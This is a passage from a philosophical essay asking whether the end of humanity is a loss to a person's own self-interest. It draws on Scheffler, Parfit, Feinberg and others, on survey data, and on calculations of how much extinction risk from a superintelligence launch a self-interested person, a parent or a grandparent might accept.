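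The pianist's concerts are like Alice's sculpture. His audience hears the same music, and for decades there will be plenty of listeners. He loses the chance to teach new children to play, and the thought that someone will play Schubert after he dies. He hardly needs a replacement for music unless it stops moving him, as it nearly did for Theo in *The Children of Men*, and in that case nothing else is likely to move him either. His last years will still be harder, because audiences will shrink and the remaining piano tuners will be old too. Timmerman accepts that replacements become scarcer as the population falls.

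Now suppose that all three die in their sleep tonight, along with everyone else. They have no time to replace anything they lose. Timmerman makes the same point about people who learn of the end just before they die, and these three never learn of it. The pianist's concerts have already done everything he wanted them to do. The researcher's unfinished work will help nobody. The teacher, who managed fairly well in the infertile world, now loses more than the pianist, because she was preparing children for adult lives that they won't have. Her work is present-oriented in Timmerman's sense, since her pupils already exist, but most of its value would have come over the next seventy years.

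According to Parfit's Success Theory, though not hedonism, these failures make the researcher's and the teacher's own lives worse, and no second career makes up for that. But the teacher's work would fail just as completely if a fire killed her and all her past and present pupils while the rest of humanity survived.

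## Whether dismay at humanity's end is self-interest or concern for others

Many events dismay people without harming them, such as an earthquake on another continent. If the end of humanity dismays people in the same way, someone who weighs an extinction gamble purely for her own sake can leave her dismay out. If it dismays them because their own lives would go worse, she has to count that loss, and her extinction penalty $E$ is above zero. Niko Kolodny's choice between dying sooner and outliving humanity's future does not settle which is true, because a 40-year-old who would die five years early so that humanity could outlive her might be doing it for others or for herself.

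### Depending on people without caring about them

Scheffler argues that our egoism has limits, because losing hope of humanity's survival would sap people's enthusiasm for life more than losing hope of their own survival does. He thinks we overlook this difference because we know the terror of expecting our own deaths but have never had to expect the end of the human race, whose survival we take for granted.

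Scheffler then notes that caring more about humanity's survival than about one's own could mean working harder to secure it or depending on it more to find life worthwhile. He holds that his arguments mostly support the second meaning, which weakens the link with altruism. In his view, people have overrated their self-sufficiency more than they have overlooked their altruism. He would rather die early than live on as the last human being, but he calls it misleading to read that preference as a sign of "hitherto unsuspected reserves of altruism".

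A perfectly selfish person could depend on future generations without caring what becomes of them, as a landlord can depend on his tenants for all his income, and she would then have a selfish reason to protect them. Scheffler welcomes this. People cannot arrange to survive their own deaths, but they can reduce the risk of nuclear war or severe climate change, and he thinks that seeing how much they depend on later generations might make them keener to do so. He also holds that humanity's survival matters to people in its own right. His view therefore combines concern for others with dependence on them, and he offers no way to measure how much each contributes.

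A person can be connected to humanity's future in several ways:

- She wants something for other people. She hopes, for example, that strangers' grandchildren will live happily.
- She wants something for her own life that later events can grant or refuse, such as having founded a school that outlasts her.
- Something good in her life depends on the future whether or not she wants anything from it, as a pianist's career depends on there being audiences.

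Her hope for strangers' grandchildren adds nothing to $E$, however strong it is. Her wish about the school adds to $E$ only if events after her death can harm her. Her dependence on the future adds to $E$ if she depends on the future itself and not only on her *confidence* in it.

Variations on Kolodny's choice can help to separate self-interest from concern for others. Suppose the woman would give up five years of her life for humanity's survival, but only four if she knew that she would forget the choice immediately and expect humanity to go on whichever option she took. The fifth year was then for her own peace of mind. Suppose also that she would give up only three if, in addition, her school were going to close soon after her death in either case. Another year was then for the school, and the remaining three are probably for the sake of strangers. On these invented figures, a hedonist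 should set $E$ for an unforeseen extinction at zero, and a believer in Parfit's Success Theory should set it at about one year, although the woman would sacrifice five.

### Wanting to live on through other people

Altshuler argues in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* (*Journal of Moral Philosophy*) that concern for humanity's future grows out of concern for our own survival. People take up projects knowing that they will die, so they choose ones that others can continue. The thought of their own deaths therefore leaves these projects intact, while the thought of extinction ruins them. A fair comparison between dismay at death and dismay at extinction would need immortals who discovered halfway through their projects that they were going to die. For example, an immortal who had set out to document the extinction of every star would be dismayed to learn this.

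Altshuler also defends a bolder claim, that caring about the collective afterlife is a way of caring about one's own survival. Robert Nozick noted that people want to leave traces of themselves, such as children, tombstones and works of art, though not traces like nail clippings. Altshuler combines this with Parfit's reductionism about personal identity, the view that a person's existence over time consists only in physical and psychological continuities. On this view, death breaks the direct links between a person's present experiences and later ones, such as memory and the carrying out of intentions, but leaves weaker links. Other people will remember her, think thoughts that hers influenced and act on her advice. If those links amount to a faint kind of survival, dismay at extinction would be self-interested, because extinction ends that survival by leaving nobody to receive her traces.

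Even if Altshuler is right, the loss is probably small. Most people's traces fade within a few generations, and their links to the person are far weaker than those between a woman at 40 and the same woman at 41. Readers who reject Parfit's view can agree with Michael Slote that authors do not literally live on in their books, because books are not parts of the people who write them. Altshuler replies that the wish to leave traces would still be a wish for survival, even if an irrational one. That may be true of the motive, but $E$ measures what a person loses, and nobody can lose a kind of survival that was never available. Altshuler also grants that people may value humanity's future for other reasons.

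The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who commented on Scheffler's lectures, also doubted that the concern is as altruistic as Scheffler implies. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he suggested that it may reflect little more than the fact that "natural selection has ensured that we have those desires". But the origin of a desire does not determine what it is a desire for. Natural selection presumably explains why parents love their children, yet parents still want what is good for the children. If people want the species to continue only because their ancestors' genes spread, they would want it whether or not it did them any good. Frankfurt's explanation therefore gives a self-interested person a reason to disregard the wish.

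Frankfurt also thought that whatever people value for its own sake would keep its value, so an artist could be enormously satisfied by painting a marvellous picture even if nobody would be around to admire it for long. Altshuler answers by imagining Frankfurt alone on an island that will sink, undiscovered, shortly after his death. He doubts that Frankfurt would still bother to write a reply to Scheffler. Frankfurt might still believe that philosophy is valuable but have no motive to do the hard work of writing it.

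This shows that people need contemporaries, and Altshuler recognizes that Frankfurt could agree. Altshuler argues that they also need a later audience, since only lasting approval distinguishes good work from a fad. Lasting approval matters a good deal to some philosophers and novelists, but it cannot matter much to a nurse or a bus driver, who can tell by the end of a shift whether the work went well.

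### Which losses in an infertile world are one's own

Suppose the 40-year-old learns tomorrow that she is living in the infertility scenario. According to hedonism, the news harms her exactly as much as it makes her experience worse. If grief and boredom made each of her remaining forty years a quarter less enjoyable, she would lose the equivalent of ten good years.

A person's dismay at humanity's end is a loss to her even if she grieves only for others. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, recalls a story about Abraham Lincoln that the philosopher Joel Feinberg used against psychological egoism, the theory that people's deepest motives are always selfish. Lincoln stopped his coach to rescue some struggling pigs, and explained that leaving them would have bothered him all day. Feinberg replied that it would not have bothered him unless he already cared about the pigs. Leaving them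 would still have made Lincoln's own day worse, even though his concern was for the pigs.

Hiller adds that Lincoln might have gladly taken a pill to stop caring about pigs, in which case the concern was not one of his deep values. Similarly, someone who would take a pill to stop minding the end of humanity has only her own distress at stake. Refusing the pill would show that a person cares about more than her feelings, but she could be refusing for other people's sake.

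On a desire theory, humanity's end can harm a person without saddening her. Feinberg distinguished the fulfilment of a want, which happens in the world, from the satisfaction a person feels when it happens. The dead feel no satisfaction, but events can still fulfil or defeat their wants. In *Harm to Others* (1984), he accepted George Pitcher's view that the harm from such events falls on the person as she was before her death.

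In Pitcher's example, if the world blew up during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, it would have been true throughout Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president. But that would have done Reagan no harm, so a later event can change what is true of a life without changing how well the life goes. A desire theorist has to add that it is bad for a school's founder if the school fails after her death, which a hedonist will deny.

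The infertility scenario avoids part of this dispute. The founder's school would run out of pupils during her lifetime, so even Ernest Partridge, who denied that events after death can alter any moment of a life, could count its closure as a failure within hers. The dispute remains for her wishes about what happens after her death, and for every wish of a woman who dies in her sleep tonight.

Desire theorists also have to decide which wishes count. Parfit's Success Theory leaves out the wish that humanity should flourish, but Feinberg was more inclusive. He thought that people have a stake in the other people and public causes they care about as ends in themselves, and that later events can damage those interests. Scheffler's account of valuing could support this view, since he thinks that anyone who values a thing acquires a stake in how it fares.

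If a woman spent thirty years campaigning to abolish nuclear weapons and humanity then died out in a nuclear war, both Parfit's view and Feinberg's would count this as a loss to her, because she wanted her own work to succeed. The two views disagree about a woman who loves humanity deeply but has never done anything for it. Parfit's view implies that humanity's end is no misfortune for her, while Feinberg's allows that it could be.

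The generous view makes self-sacrifice hard to explain. Suppose the woman who loves humanity dies at 40 to save it. On this view, humanity's survival counts as a gain in her own life, so if she loves humanity enough, dying was the best thing she could have done for herself. Most people would say she gave up her own good for something she cared about more. That is a reason to prefer the narrower view and leave love of humanity out of $E$.

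On an objective list theory, a person who learns that humanity will end keeps most of what makes her life good. She can still have friends, learn things and enjoy music. If she wanted children and has none, she loses the chance to be a parent, though she would also lose it if she alone died tonight. Whether she loses achievement depends on what achievement is. If it means doing something difficult well, a mathematician who has proved a hard theorem keeps her achievement when humanity ends. If it means producing results that last, an engineer whose bridge should have carried traffic for two hundred years loses most of hers.

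Some list theorists would add meaning, understood as contributing to something larger than oneself, to the list. In the infertile world, a person could still contribute to the lives of eight billion others. A theorist could insist that meaning requires being part of a history that continues, but she would need to explain why this is good *for the person*, and not just something that someone who cares about humanity would want. Otherwise, adding it to the list merely assumes that humanity's end is a personal loss.

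### What people say in surveys

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested how bad people find extinction. They described three outcomes adapted from a thought experiment of Parfit's: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most participants ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everybody worst. The researchers asked those participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. Someone who mainly minds the deaths should choose the first, because it involves four times as many deaths. Someone who mainly minds the loss of humanity's future should choose the second, because humanity can recover from losing 80% of its people.

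Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned other participants to altered versions. In one, the catastrophe struck zebras, and in another it left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children but killed nobody. They reminded a third group to consider the long-term consequences, and told a fourth that if humanity survived, it would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. They ran the experiment on 1,251 people in Britain and repeated it on 855 in the United States.

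| Version | British participants who thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| People die, no prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, survivors' descendants have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

The sterility version is close to the infertility scenario. If people thought humanity's future was what made their own activities worthwhile, we would expect most to choose the step from 80% to 100%, which separates some human future from none. Fewer than half did in Britain and fewer than a third in the United States. In the United States, the difference from the unprompted version was too small to rule out chance.

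This is only weak evidence against Scheffler. If 80% of people became sterile, a participant would probably be among them, and that personal loss might explain why the earlier step seemed greater. The participants were also comparing outcomes for the world, not predicting how they would feel about their work if everyone were infertile.

The prospect of a wonderful future changed people's answers most. Someone who needed successors only to give her own work a point would have less reason to care whether they were happy, so the change seems to reflect concern for the people who would live in that future. Schubert and colleagues also asked 71 people who had named reducing the risk of such catastrophes as their most important cause. Of those who gave the usual ranking, 86% found the step to extinction greater even without a prompt. The study gives no evidence that they thought so out of self-interest.

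More recent surveys asked why people think extinction is bad, though they did not repeat the comparison between 80% and 100%. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% to 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample called extinction within the next hundred years bad, while 7% to 9% called it good. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. Only the last could be a loss to the respondent, and it would not apply to a painless extinction. The evidence is limited because the researchers supplied the list of reasons, and because people may not notice the dependence Scheffler describes.

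People's answers also vary with how the question is asked. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction alone, 63% of an American sample agreed that preventing it should be society's very highest priority. When they asked another American sample to rank it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. The second group may have been putting the needs of living strangers ahead of those of unborn ones, in which case both answers would reflect concern for others.

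### Apples and oranges

Hiller's objection to Scheffler's comparison between mortality and extinction starts with a traveller who crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. If she loses the apples, she will manage on the oranges, but if she then loses the oranges, she will die. This does not show that oranges matter more than apples, because if she had lost the oranges first, the same reasoning would imply that apples matter more.

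In the same way, people may accept their own deaths calmly only because humanity will continue, and might accept the end of humanity calmly if they could live indefinitely. Hiller thinks the way to find out which they value more is to ask them to choose between a normal lifespan with generations to follow and an indefinite life with none. He suspects that many, if not most, would choose to live indefinitely.

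That is a good objection to Scheffler's comparison, but Hiller's choice differs from an extinction gamble, in which a winner probably gets both a long life and a human future and a loser gets neither. To illustrate Scheffler's reasoning, Hiller assigns 11,000 units of value to having both, 10,000 to a normal life followed by future generations, and 100 to a normal life with none to follow. On those numbers, winning adds 1,000 and losing takes away about 9,900, so the gamble is worth taking only if the risk is below roughly 9%. The traveller would be just as cautious, whichever fruit matters more. But Hiller's numbers stand for everything people value, including other people's lives, so a purely selfish person can use them only after subtracting whatever she values for others' sake.

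Hiller thinks philosophers should consult social science to settle how much people value the future. Economists and psychologists have found that people heavily discount benefits to later generations, and high carbon emissions are further evidence of this. But he cites research on what the psychologist Erik Erikson called generativity, a concern for later generations that tends to grow as people age, partly from a wish to leave a legacy. He also grants that everyday purchases may be a poor guide to people's deepest values.

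Hiller denies that the wish for a legacy is selfish, because people who want one must value those who will maintain it. Altshuler treats much the same wish as a wish to survive. Neither account fits everyone, since a politician can want statues in every town without caring about the people who will walk past them.

### The 2026 argument over what people care about

When Bostrom posted his paper on the online forum LessWrong, critics objected that his calculation counted people's years and health but not their wishes, such as the wish that the world should not end. He agreed that people have such wishes and said he had left this one for possible future work. One critic was confident that practically any elected politician would call universal infertility extremely catastrophic, even if everyone now alive lived happily, and pointed out that governments plan nuclear waste storage centuries ahead.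 Bostrom replied that governments spend far less on such things than on people now alive, and often leave later generations with heavy debts.

Defenders of the paper, among them Matthew Barnett, doubted that concern about humanity's end outweighs people's interest in their own and their families' lives. They pointed to falling birth rates, politics that is nearly always about the living, and emissions that keep rising after decades of debate. They also cited the finding that most people do not consider extinction uniquely bad.

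Most of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A couple who decide to have one child still care whether other people have children. We can learn little from private spending, because one person's money barely changes the risk. Schubert and colleagues' participants were comparing extinction with the deaths of more than six billion people. In a separate American sample, 78% called extinction bad and, on average, participants rated humanity's need to prevent it 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. But the politician's horror at universal infertility does not show that people would give up much of their own lives to prevent it.

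The two sides mainly disagreed about how much people care, which matters a great deal for what a government should do on their behalf but less for a self-interested person. If the critics are right, many people would refuse Bostrom's gamble because they care about humanity's future, but they could be sacrificing their own interests, like a parent who turns down a well-paid job that would harm the children. If the defenders are right, $E$ is probably small for most people, because those who care little about the distant future are unlikely to have staked much of their own lives on it.

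## Whether concern for one's children counts as self-interest

Suppose a 45-year-old mother can expect to live another 35 years and her ten-year-old daughter another 70. The daughter would survive her mother's ordinary death tonight, but not human extinction. Most parents would mind their child's death more than anything else about extinction, so a parent's extinction penalty $E$ depends heavily on whether that death is also a loss to the parent. If the daughter's years count for the mother exactly as her own do, the daughter's death adds 70 years to the penalty, twice what the mother loses by dying. If the daughter's death is a loss only to the daughter, it adds nothing.

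### Part of a parent's good, or altruism towards one's own

Aristotle thought that parents love their children as part of themselves, and many parents would agree. On this inclusive view, a daughter's good life is part of what makes her mother's life good. The daughter's early death therefore makes the mother's life worse, even if the mother never learns of it.

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad called a parent's love for their children "self-referential altruism", meaning concern for others that is limited to those with a special connection to oneself, such as one's children, friends or country. When a mother cares about "my daughter", the word "my" identifies whom she cares about, but her aim is still her daughter's good rather than her own.

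The biblical judgement of Solomon supports Broad's view. Two women claim the same baby, and when the king proposes to cut him in half, the real mother begs the king to give him to her rival. She is willing to give up raising him and being known as his mother, which is most of what she could gain from having him. She might not have done as much for a stranger's baby, but that would show she is partial to her own child rather than selfish.

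The main theories of well-being also give the inclusive view little support when mother and daughter die together without warning. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) counts knowing that one's child is happy as a pleasure. But a mother who dies in her sleep had that pleasure until her last evening, so a hedonist would say the daughter's death was no loss to her.

Under Parfit's Success Theory, she loses something if she fails as a parent. She has spent ten years preparing her daughter for an adulthood that never comes, so this part of $E$ is above zero, but it is hard to believe that it amounts to 70 years. An objective list theory that includes being a good parent adds little, since she may already have been one.

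### Why a parent's sacrifice has to cost her something

A defender of the inclusive view could turn to a broader desire theory, on which a person's good is whatever she most wants, all things considered, when she knows the facts. If the mother wants her daughter's happiness above everything else, that happiness is the greatest good in her own life. Such a theory has trouble with the woman who dies to save humanity, and Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, showed that the trouble is general, because the theory makes every self-sacrifice impossible. Self-sacrifice means willingly and knowingly making oneself worse off than one could have been. But a person who acts willingly and knows the facts is doing what she most wants, and the theory counts that as best for her.

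Overvold imagined a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. His only asset is a large life insurance policy, so he kills himself, and all four sons graduate and live happily. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, adds that if the father had lived, he would have got over his guilt and enjoyed a long and satisfying life. The father plainly made a sacrifice, yet the generous theory implies that he did what was best for himself. Richard Brandt, who had defended a theory of this sort, accepted the criticism.

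The same thought sets an upper limit on $E$. Suppose the mother dies pushing her daughter out of the path of a lorry. If the daughter's 70 years were fully part of the mother's good, the mother would have given up 35 years to gain 70 and been better off. People call her act a sacrifice because it left her worse off. Anyone who agrees has to think that her daughter's survival was worth less than 35 years *to the mother*, however much she loved her. The daughter's death can then add at most 35 years to the mother's extinction penalty, rather than 70.

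Someone could reply that the mother's death was no sacrifice, because she could never have been happy again after watching her daughter die. Heathwood makes a similar argument about milder cases, such as a donor who is better off giving because she would feel so guilty if she didn't. He still thinks such people deserve praise. But this reply depends on what the mother would have felt afterwards, so it doesn't apply to an extinction that she would not live to grieve over.

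Overvold's own solution would make this part of $E$ zero. He proposed that a desire bears on a person's self-interest only if it is for something that logically requires her to exist at the time. The mother's wish to watch her daughter graduate passes this test, but she would also lose that if she alone died. Her wish that her daughter graduate fails the test, because it could come true without her. Overvold accepted that a child's fate can affect a parent's happiness, but only by causing something in the parent's own life. His rule is stricter than Parfit's Success Theory, which allows that a parent's efforts can fail after her death.

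Heathwood thinks this restriction excludes too much. If a fan's dearest wish tonight is for her team to win, something goes well for her when it does, even though the team could have won without her. He would count every desire, but compare lives by adding up how well each one satisfies the desires the person would have while living it, rather than by which life the person prefers. On this view, the long life is better for the father because it contains decades of satisfied desires, even though he prefers the short one in which his sons go to college. So he can knowingly choose what is worse for himself.

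This leaves room for self-sacrifice while still letting children count towards a parent's self-interest. Heathwood lists the sons' education among the satisfactions of the father's short life, even though the eldest starts college four years after his death. By the same reasoning, an extinction that killed the daughter would frustrate one of her mother's strongest desires and make $E$ positive. That is only one strong desire among the thousands in a life, however, and it could hardly outweigh everything the mother might do and enjoy in another 35 years. How much it weighs is a matter of judgement, but valuing it at a few years of her life is easier to defend than valuing it at several decades.

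### Having a reason without having an interest

A parent might wonder why any of this should affect what she does. Caring about her daughter seems reason enough to take her into account, whether or not philosophers call that concern self-interest.

Parfit's distinction between two theories of rationality explains why she is right. According to the self-interest theory, a rational person aims to make her own life go as well as possible for her. The mother's reasons to protect her daughter then depend on how much her daughter's life adds to her own, and if dying under the lorry is worse for her overall, she acts irrationally. According to the present-aim theory, what a person has most reason to do depends on what she cares about now, whether that is herself or someone else. The mother can then have an excellent reason to die for her daughter even if doing so is worse for her. Parfit favoured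 a critical version of this theory, on which some aims can be irrational however strongly a person holds them.

Parfit also argued that the self-interest theory is unstable and open to attack from both sides, because it treats differences between people as all-important and differences between times as unimportant. If a self-interested father asks why he should care about years that belong to his son, someone can ask why he should care *now* about years in his own distant future. The self-interest theory requires him to give equal weight to every part of his future, and the case for accepting enormous risks relies on this.

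On the present-aim theory, a mother can rationally care intensely about her daughter's next ten years and hardly at all about her own life nine centuries from now. She could reject a gamble that she should take under the self-interest theory, without being mistaken about what is good for her.

### A yes-or-no launch

Now suppose the mother has to choose between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. If the launch succeeds, she and her daughter each get 1,400 years, the figure Bostrom uses. For herself alone, she should accept a risk of up to $1 - 35/1400$, or 97.5%. If she gives each of her daughter's years a weight of $w$ compared with her own, her acceptable risk becomes

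$$x < 1-\frac{35+70w}{1400\,(1+w)}.$$

With $w = 1$, this is about 96%. Counting her daughter adds 70 years to what she could lose, but it also adds 1,400 years to what she could win. If she counted her daughter's loss but not her daughter's gain, she would wrongly get 93%. Even a mother who cared only about her daughter would accept 95%.

A child makes more difference when the gain from a launch is smaller. The next table repeats the calculation for a mother who discounts future years by 3% a year, using Bostrom's method, and for a launch that would give her and her child only 20 extra years each.

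| Prize for each of them | Mother counts only herself | Both count equally | Mother counts only her daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.5% | 96% | 95% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 48% | 39% | 31% |
| 20 extra years | 36% | 28% | 22% |

In the last two rows, a parent who gives her daughter full weight should accept roughly a fifth less risk than one who thinks only of herself. The length of the prize and the discount rate affect the acceptable risk far more.

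These figures leave out descendants who don't exist yet. A mother who also counted her unborn grandchildren and their descendants would be closer to the head of a dynasty in Growiec and Prettner's model, for whom extinction is far worse than her own death.

A parent can estimate her own $w$ from what she would pay for safety. Suppose her daughter has twice as many years left to live as she does, and she would pay twice as much to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death from her daughter as from herself. She then values their years equally, and her $w$ is 1. But part of what she would pay for is protection from her own grief. In a sudden extinction she would not live to grieve, so an estimate based on this payment would overstate how much she should add to $E$.

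### When to launch

Children can matter more to the timing of a launch, because waiting helps the young and hurts the old. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% if the launch happens today and 5% if it happens in 20 years. Suppose also that the daughter has a 99% chance of living another 20 years, her mother 90%, and her 80-year-old grandmother 10%. To benefit from a later launch, each of them must live to see it and then survive it.

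| Person | Chance of a successful launch now | Chance of living to see one in 20 years | Change from waiting, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter, 10 | 80% | 94% | +14 |
| Mother, 45 | 80% | 86% | +6 |
| Grandmother, 80 | 80% | 10% | −70 |

The daughter and her mother should each want to wait, and the grandmother should want a launch today. If the grandmother also cares about her granddaughter, she should favour waiting only if she weighs the child's interests about five times as heavily as her own (70 divided by 14). Counting the ordinary years that each of them would live during the wait lowers this to about four and a half. Some grandmothers do love their grandchildren that much, but a grandmother who favoured waiting for that reason would be sacrificing her own interests.

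Bostrom mentions such a grandparent and then argues that concerns like this roughly cancel out across a population. Old people may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but young people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents. He also finds it unclear whether friendship favors an earlier or later launch, because very old people have lost many of their friends and very young people haven't made many yet.

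For a family or a population as a whole, he is right if the love is equally strong in both directions. If the three people in the table have no concern for one another, they lose a total of about 51 points by waiting. If each cares about each of the others half as much as herself, the total loss doubles to about 102 points, so the sum still favours launching today.

For any one person, the concerns don't cancel out. Waiting raises the granddaughter's chance by 14 points and lowers her grandmother's by 70, so the granddaughter should switch to wanting a launch today if she gives her grandmother more than a fifth of the weight she gives herself. Mutual love moves everyone towards the choice that is better for the person with the most at stake. Here that is the grandmother. But if today's risk were 60%, waiting would raise the granddaughter's chance by 54 points and lower her grandmother's by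 only 30, so the grandmother should want to wait if she gave the child a little more than half the weight she gives herself.

Parents also often seem to love their children more than their children love them, which would push the total towards a later launch. The imbalance would have to be very large to change the result in the first example. Even if the granddaughter cared nothing for her grandmother, the grandmother would have to weigh her granddaughter's interests more than four times as heavily as her own before their combined total favoured waiting. Bostrom identifies another effect that favours a later launch, which he calls subtle and second-order. If a government gives extra weight to old people because they are worse off, it also gives extra weight to the people they love, who are mostly younger.

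People's opinions about AI are therefore a poor guide to their narrow interests. A grandmother who campaigns for a pause may know that she will probably die before it ends.

### When every parent puts her own child first

Suppose 1,000 AI researchers each have a seriously ill child. Each can cut a corner that brings a cure sooner and raises her own child's chance of survival by five percentage points. Doing so also adds a hundredth of a point to everyone's risk of extinction. Each researcher helps her own child by cutting the corner, but if they all do it, the added extinction risk lowers every child's chance of survival by ten points, which is more than the five points gained.

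Parfit called cases with this structure Parent's Dilemmas. Their implications depend on whether parental concern is self-interest. If it is, the researchers have made no mistake in their reasoning, because the self-interest theory is only about how each individual can do best for herself. But most people think parents also have a duty to put their own children first. Parfit argued that a morality has to work when everybody follows it, so a duty that leaves every child worse off needs revising. He thought that if the researchers could talk to one another, this duty would require each of them to promise not to favour her own child, on condition that all the others promised the same.

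A purely self-interested researcher who counted her child's life as part of her own good would have just as much reason to make that promise. Once the others had made it too, she would do best to break it in secret.

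## Whether the person who lives for centuries would still be you

If the 40-year-old won Bostrom's gamble, she could still be alive in the year 3000. By then she might remember almost nothing of her present life, and her friends, work and opinions would have changed many times over. The case for accepting large risks assumes that a good year in that distant life matters to her now exactly as much as next year does. Parfit's work on personal identity gives the main reason to doubt this, and also a reason to think that ordinary death is a smaller loss to a person than extinction is.

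### What Parfit thought matters in survival

Most people believe that whether some future person will be them is a deep fact about the world, with a yes or no answer. Parfit's reductionism denies this, because it holds that there is no further fact, such as a soul, beyond physical and psychological continuity. *Personal Identity and Rationality* (Parfit, 1982) compares people with nations. Saxon England and Tudor England were both England, but nobody thinks that a hidden essence passed from one to the other. Once we know how the people, the culture and the political system carried on, there is nothing left to find out about whether the nation survived.

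Parfit's best-known example is a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys his body and builds an exact copy on Mars. The copy remembers pressing the button, and many readers would say that the traveller has arrived. In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, an extract from *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit then imagines a new scanner that leaves the original alive but damages his heart, so he has only a few days to live. He talks by video to his copy, who promises to look after his wife and children and finish his book. Now it seems obvious that the copy is somebody else, although the copy is no different from before.

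A second example supports Parfit's conclusion more directly:

1. A person can survive the loss of half her brain, and she would survive if a surgeon moved her whole brain into another body.
2. So she would also survive if one half were destroyed and the surgeon moved only the other half.
3. Now suppose the surgeon moves each half into a different body, and two people wake up with her memories and character.
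4. They cannot both be her, because they are two different people, and neither has a better claim than the other. The best description is that neither of them is her.
5. But her relation to each of them contains everything it would have contained if the other half had been lost.

Parfit concluded that she should regard the operation as about as good as ordinary survival, even though she would no longer exist. Anyone who feared it as much as death would "confuse two with zero". So what matters in survival is the psychological relations that normally come with identity, not identity itself.

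Those relations come in two kinds, which Parfit (1973) illustrated with memory. If a woman cannot remember a particular day thirty years ago, no direct memory links her to it. But a chain of memories does if, on every day since, she remembered the day before. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, including intentions, beliefs and character traits as well as memories, and psychological continuity consists of chains of these links. In a thousand-year life, the chain might never break even though hardly any direct links reached from one end to the other.

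### How much fading connections shrink the prize

Parfit used connectedness to attack the idea that a rational person must care equally about every part of her future. Defenders of that idea can say that she will be just as much herself at 900 as she is now. Parfit answered that cousins are just as much relatives as children are, and so are birds, since we share ancestors with them. Yet nobody thinks it irrational to leave more money to one's children than to cousins or birds. He thought it was likewise not irrational to care less about any relation that matters where it holds to a lesser degree.

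Parfit claimed only that people *may* care less about their distant years, and he allowed that actual lives might always contain enough connectedness to justify equal concern. That defence is plausible for a life of 80 years but much less so for one of 1,400, because he also thought that if hardly any connectedness remained, we would have to regard the relation as less significant.

Parfit did not think that caring less about one's distant years makes them less valuable. In his view, a young man who refuses to save for old age because he expects to be a very different person by then acts against his own best interests, even if he is not irrational. McMahan holds in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests* that the strength of a person's present interest in a future benefit depends on both the size of the benefit and how strongly she is now related to the person who will receive it. The interest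 itself therefore weakens as that relation does.

McMahan's main argument for this concerns deaths at the beginning of life. If the badness of a death depended only on the years it took away, the worst time to die would be right after one begins to exist, so a fetus would lose more by dying than a young adult would. He finds that deeply implausible. He thinks the fetus loses less because it has almost no psychological connection to the adult it would have become. The 40-year-old is connected to her next few decades far more strongly than a fetus is to its adult life, but perhaps not to her tenth century.

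The effect on an extinction gamble is easy to calculate. Suppose her yearly risk of death is $m$, and her concern for her future fades at a constant rate $d$ as the connections weaken. The chance that she is alive after $t$ years is $e^{-mt}$, and the weight she now gives to that time is $e^{-dt}$. The present value of her future, in years, is then

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-mt}\,e^{-dt}\,dt=\frac{1}{m+d}.$$

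With Bostrom's figures, $m_0$ is 1/40 if nobody launches superintelligence and $m_1$ is 1/1400 if a launch succeeds. A launch that kills everyone with probability $x$ is better for her than no launch if

$$\frac{1-x}{m_1+d}>\frac{1}{m_0+d}\quad\Rightarrow\quad x<1-\frac{m_1+d}{m_0+d}.$$

If her concern for her future self doesn't fade, her acceptable risk remains 97%. If it fades by 2% a year, the 1,400 years are worth 48 years to her now and the 40 years are worth 22, so her acceptable risk is 54%. If it fades by 10% a year, the two futures are worth 9.9 and 8 years, and her acceptable risk is 19%. Fading concern makes dying now less of a loss, which is a reason to accept more risk, but it reduces the value of the 1,400 years far more.

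Bostrom's average person has the same yearly risk of death at every age. A healthy 40-year-old, though, can be nearly certain of living through the next few decades, the ones she cares about most, while her 85-year-old father has little to lose. In the table, she lives exactly forty more years if there is no launch, and he has a constant one-in-five risk of dying each year.

| Concern fades each year by | Bostrom's average person | Healthy woman of 40 | Father of 85 |
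|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 97% | 99.6% |
| 2% | 54% | 43% | 91% |
| 10% | 19% | 1% | 66% |

The arithmetic is the same as for ordinary time discounting, but the reason for the discount suggests a different pattern. Parfit thought that fading connections would seldom matter over the near future. A person may be as closely connected to herself five years from now as five minutes from now, but less closely to herself fifty years from now. If the average person cared fully about the next fifty years and not at all about anything later, the acceptable risk would be 42%.

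A little concern that never fades has the opposite effect. Suppose 95% of her concern fades by 2% a year and the other 5% lasts indefinitely. Her acceptable risk is then 80%, because 5% of 1,400 years is 70 years, more than she could expect without a launch. McMahan gives some support for lasting concern. He imagines a man whose memories, beliefs and character will all be erased while his brain stays conscious, and who will be tortured immediately afterwards. It still seems rational for the man to dread the torture. But McMahan thinks this bare continuity of consciousness supports much weaker concern, if any, for benefits in the distant future. So whether her acceptable risk is 54% or 80% depends on a small amount of lasting concern that nobody knows how to measure.

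If the 40-year-old refuses the gamble and dies at 80, McMahan's reasoning about injuries before birth implies that no later self can complain of being ignored, since there will never be a woman of 400 who wants to go on living. A fetus has little present interest in its adult health, but injuring it is still wrong because the injury will frustrate the strong interests of the adult it becomes. Abortion prevents those interests from ever arising, as refusing the gamble does for the interests of the woman of 400.

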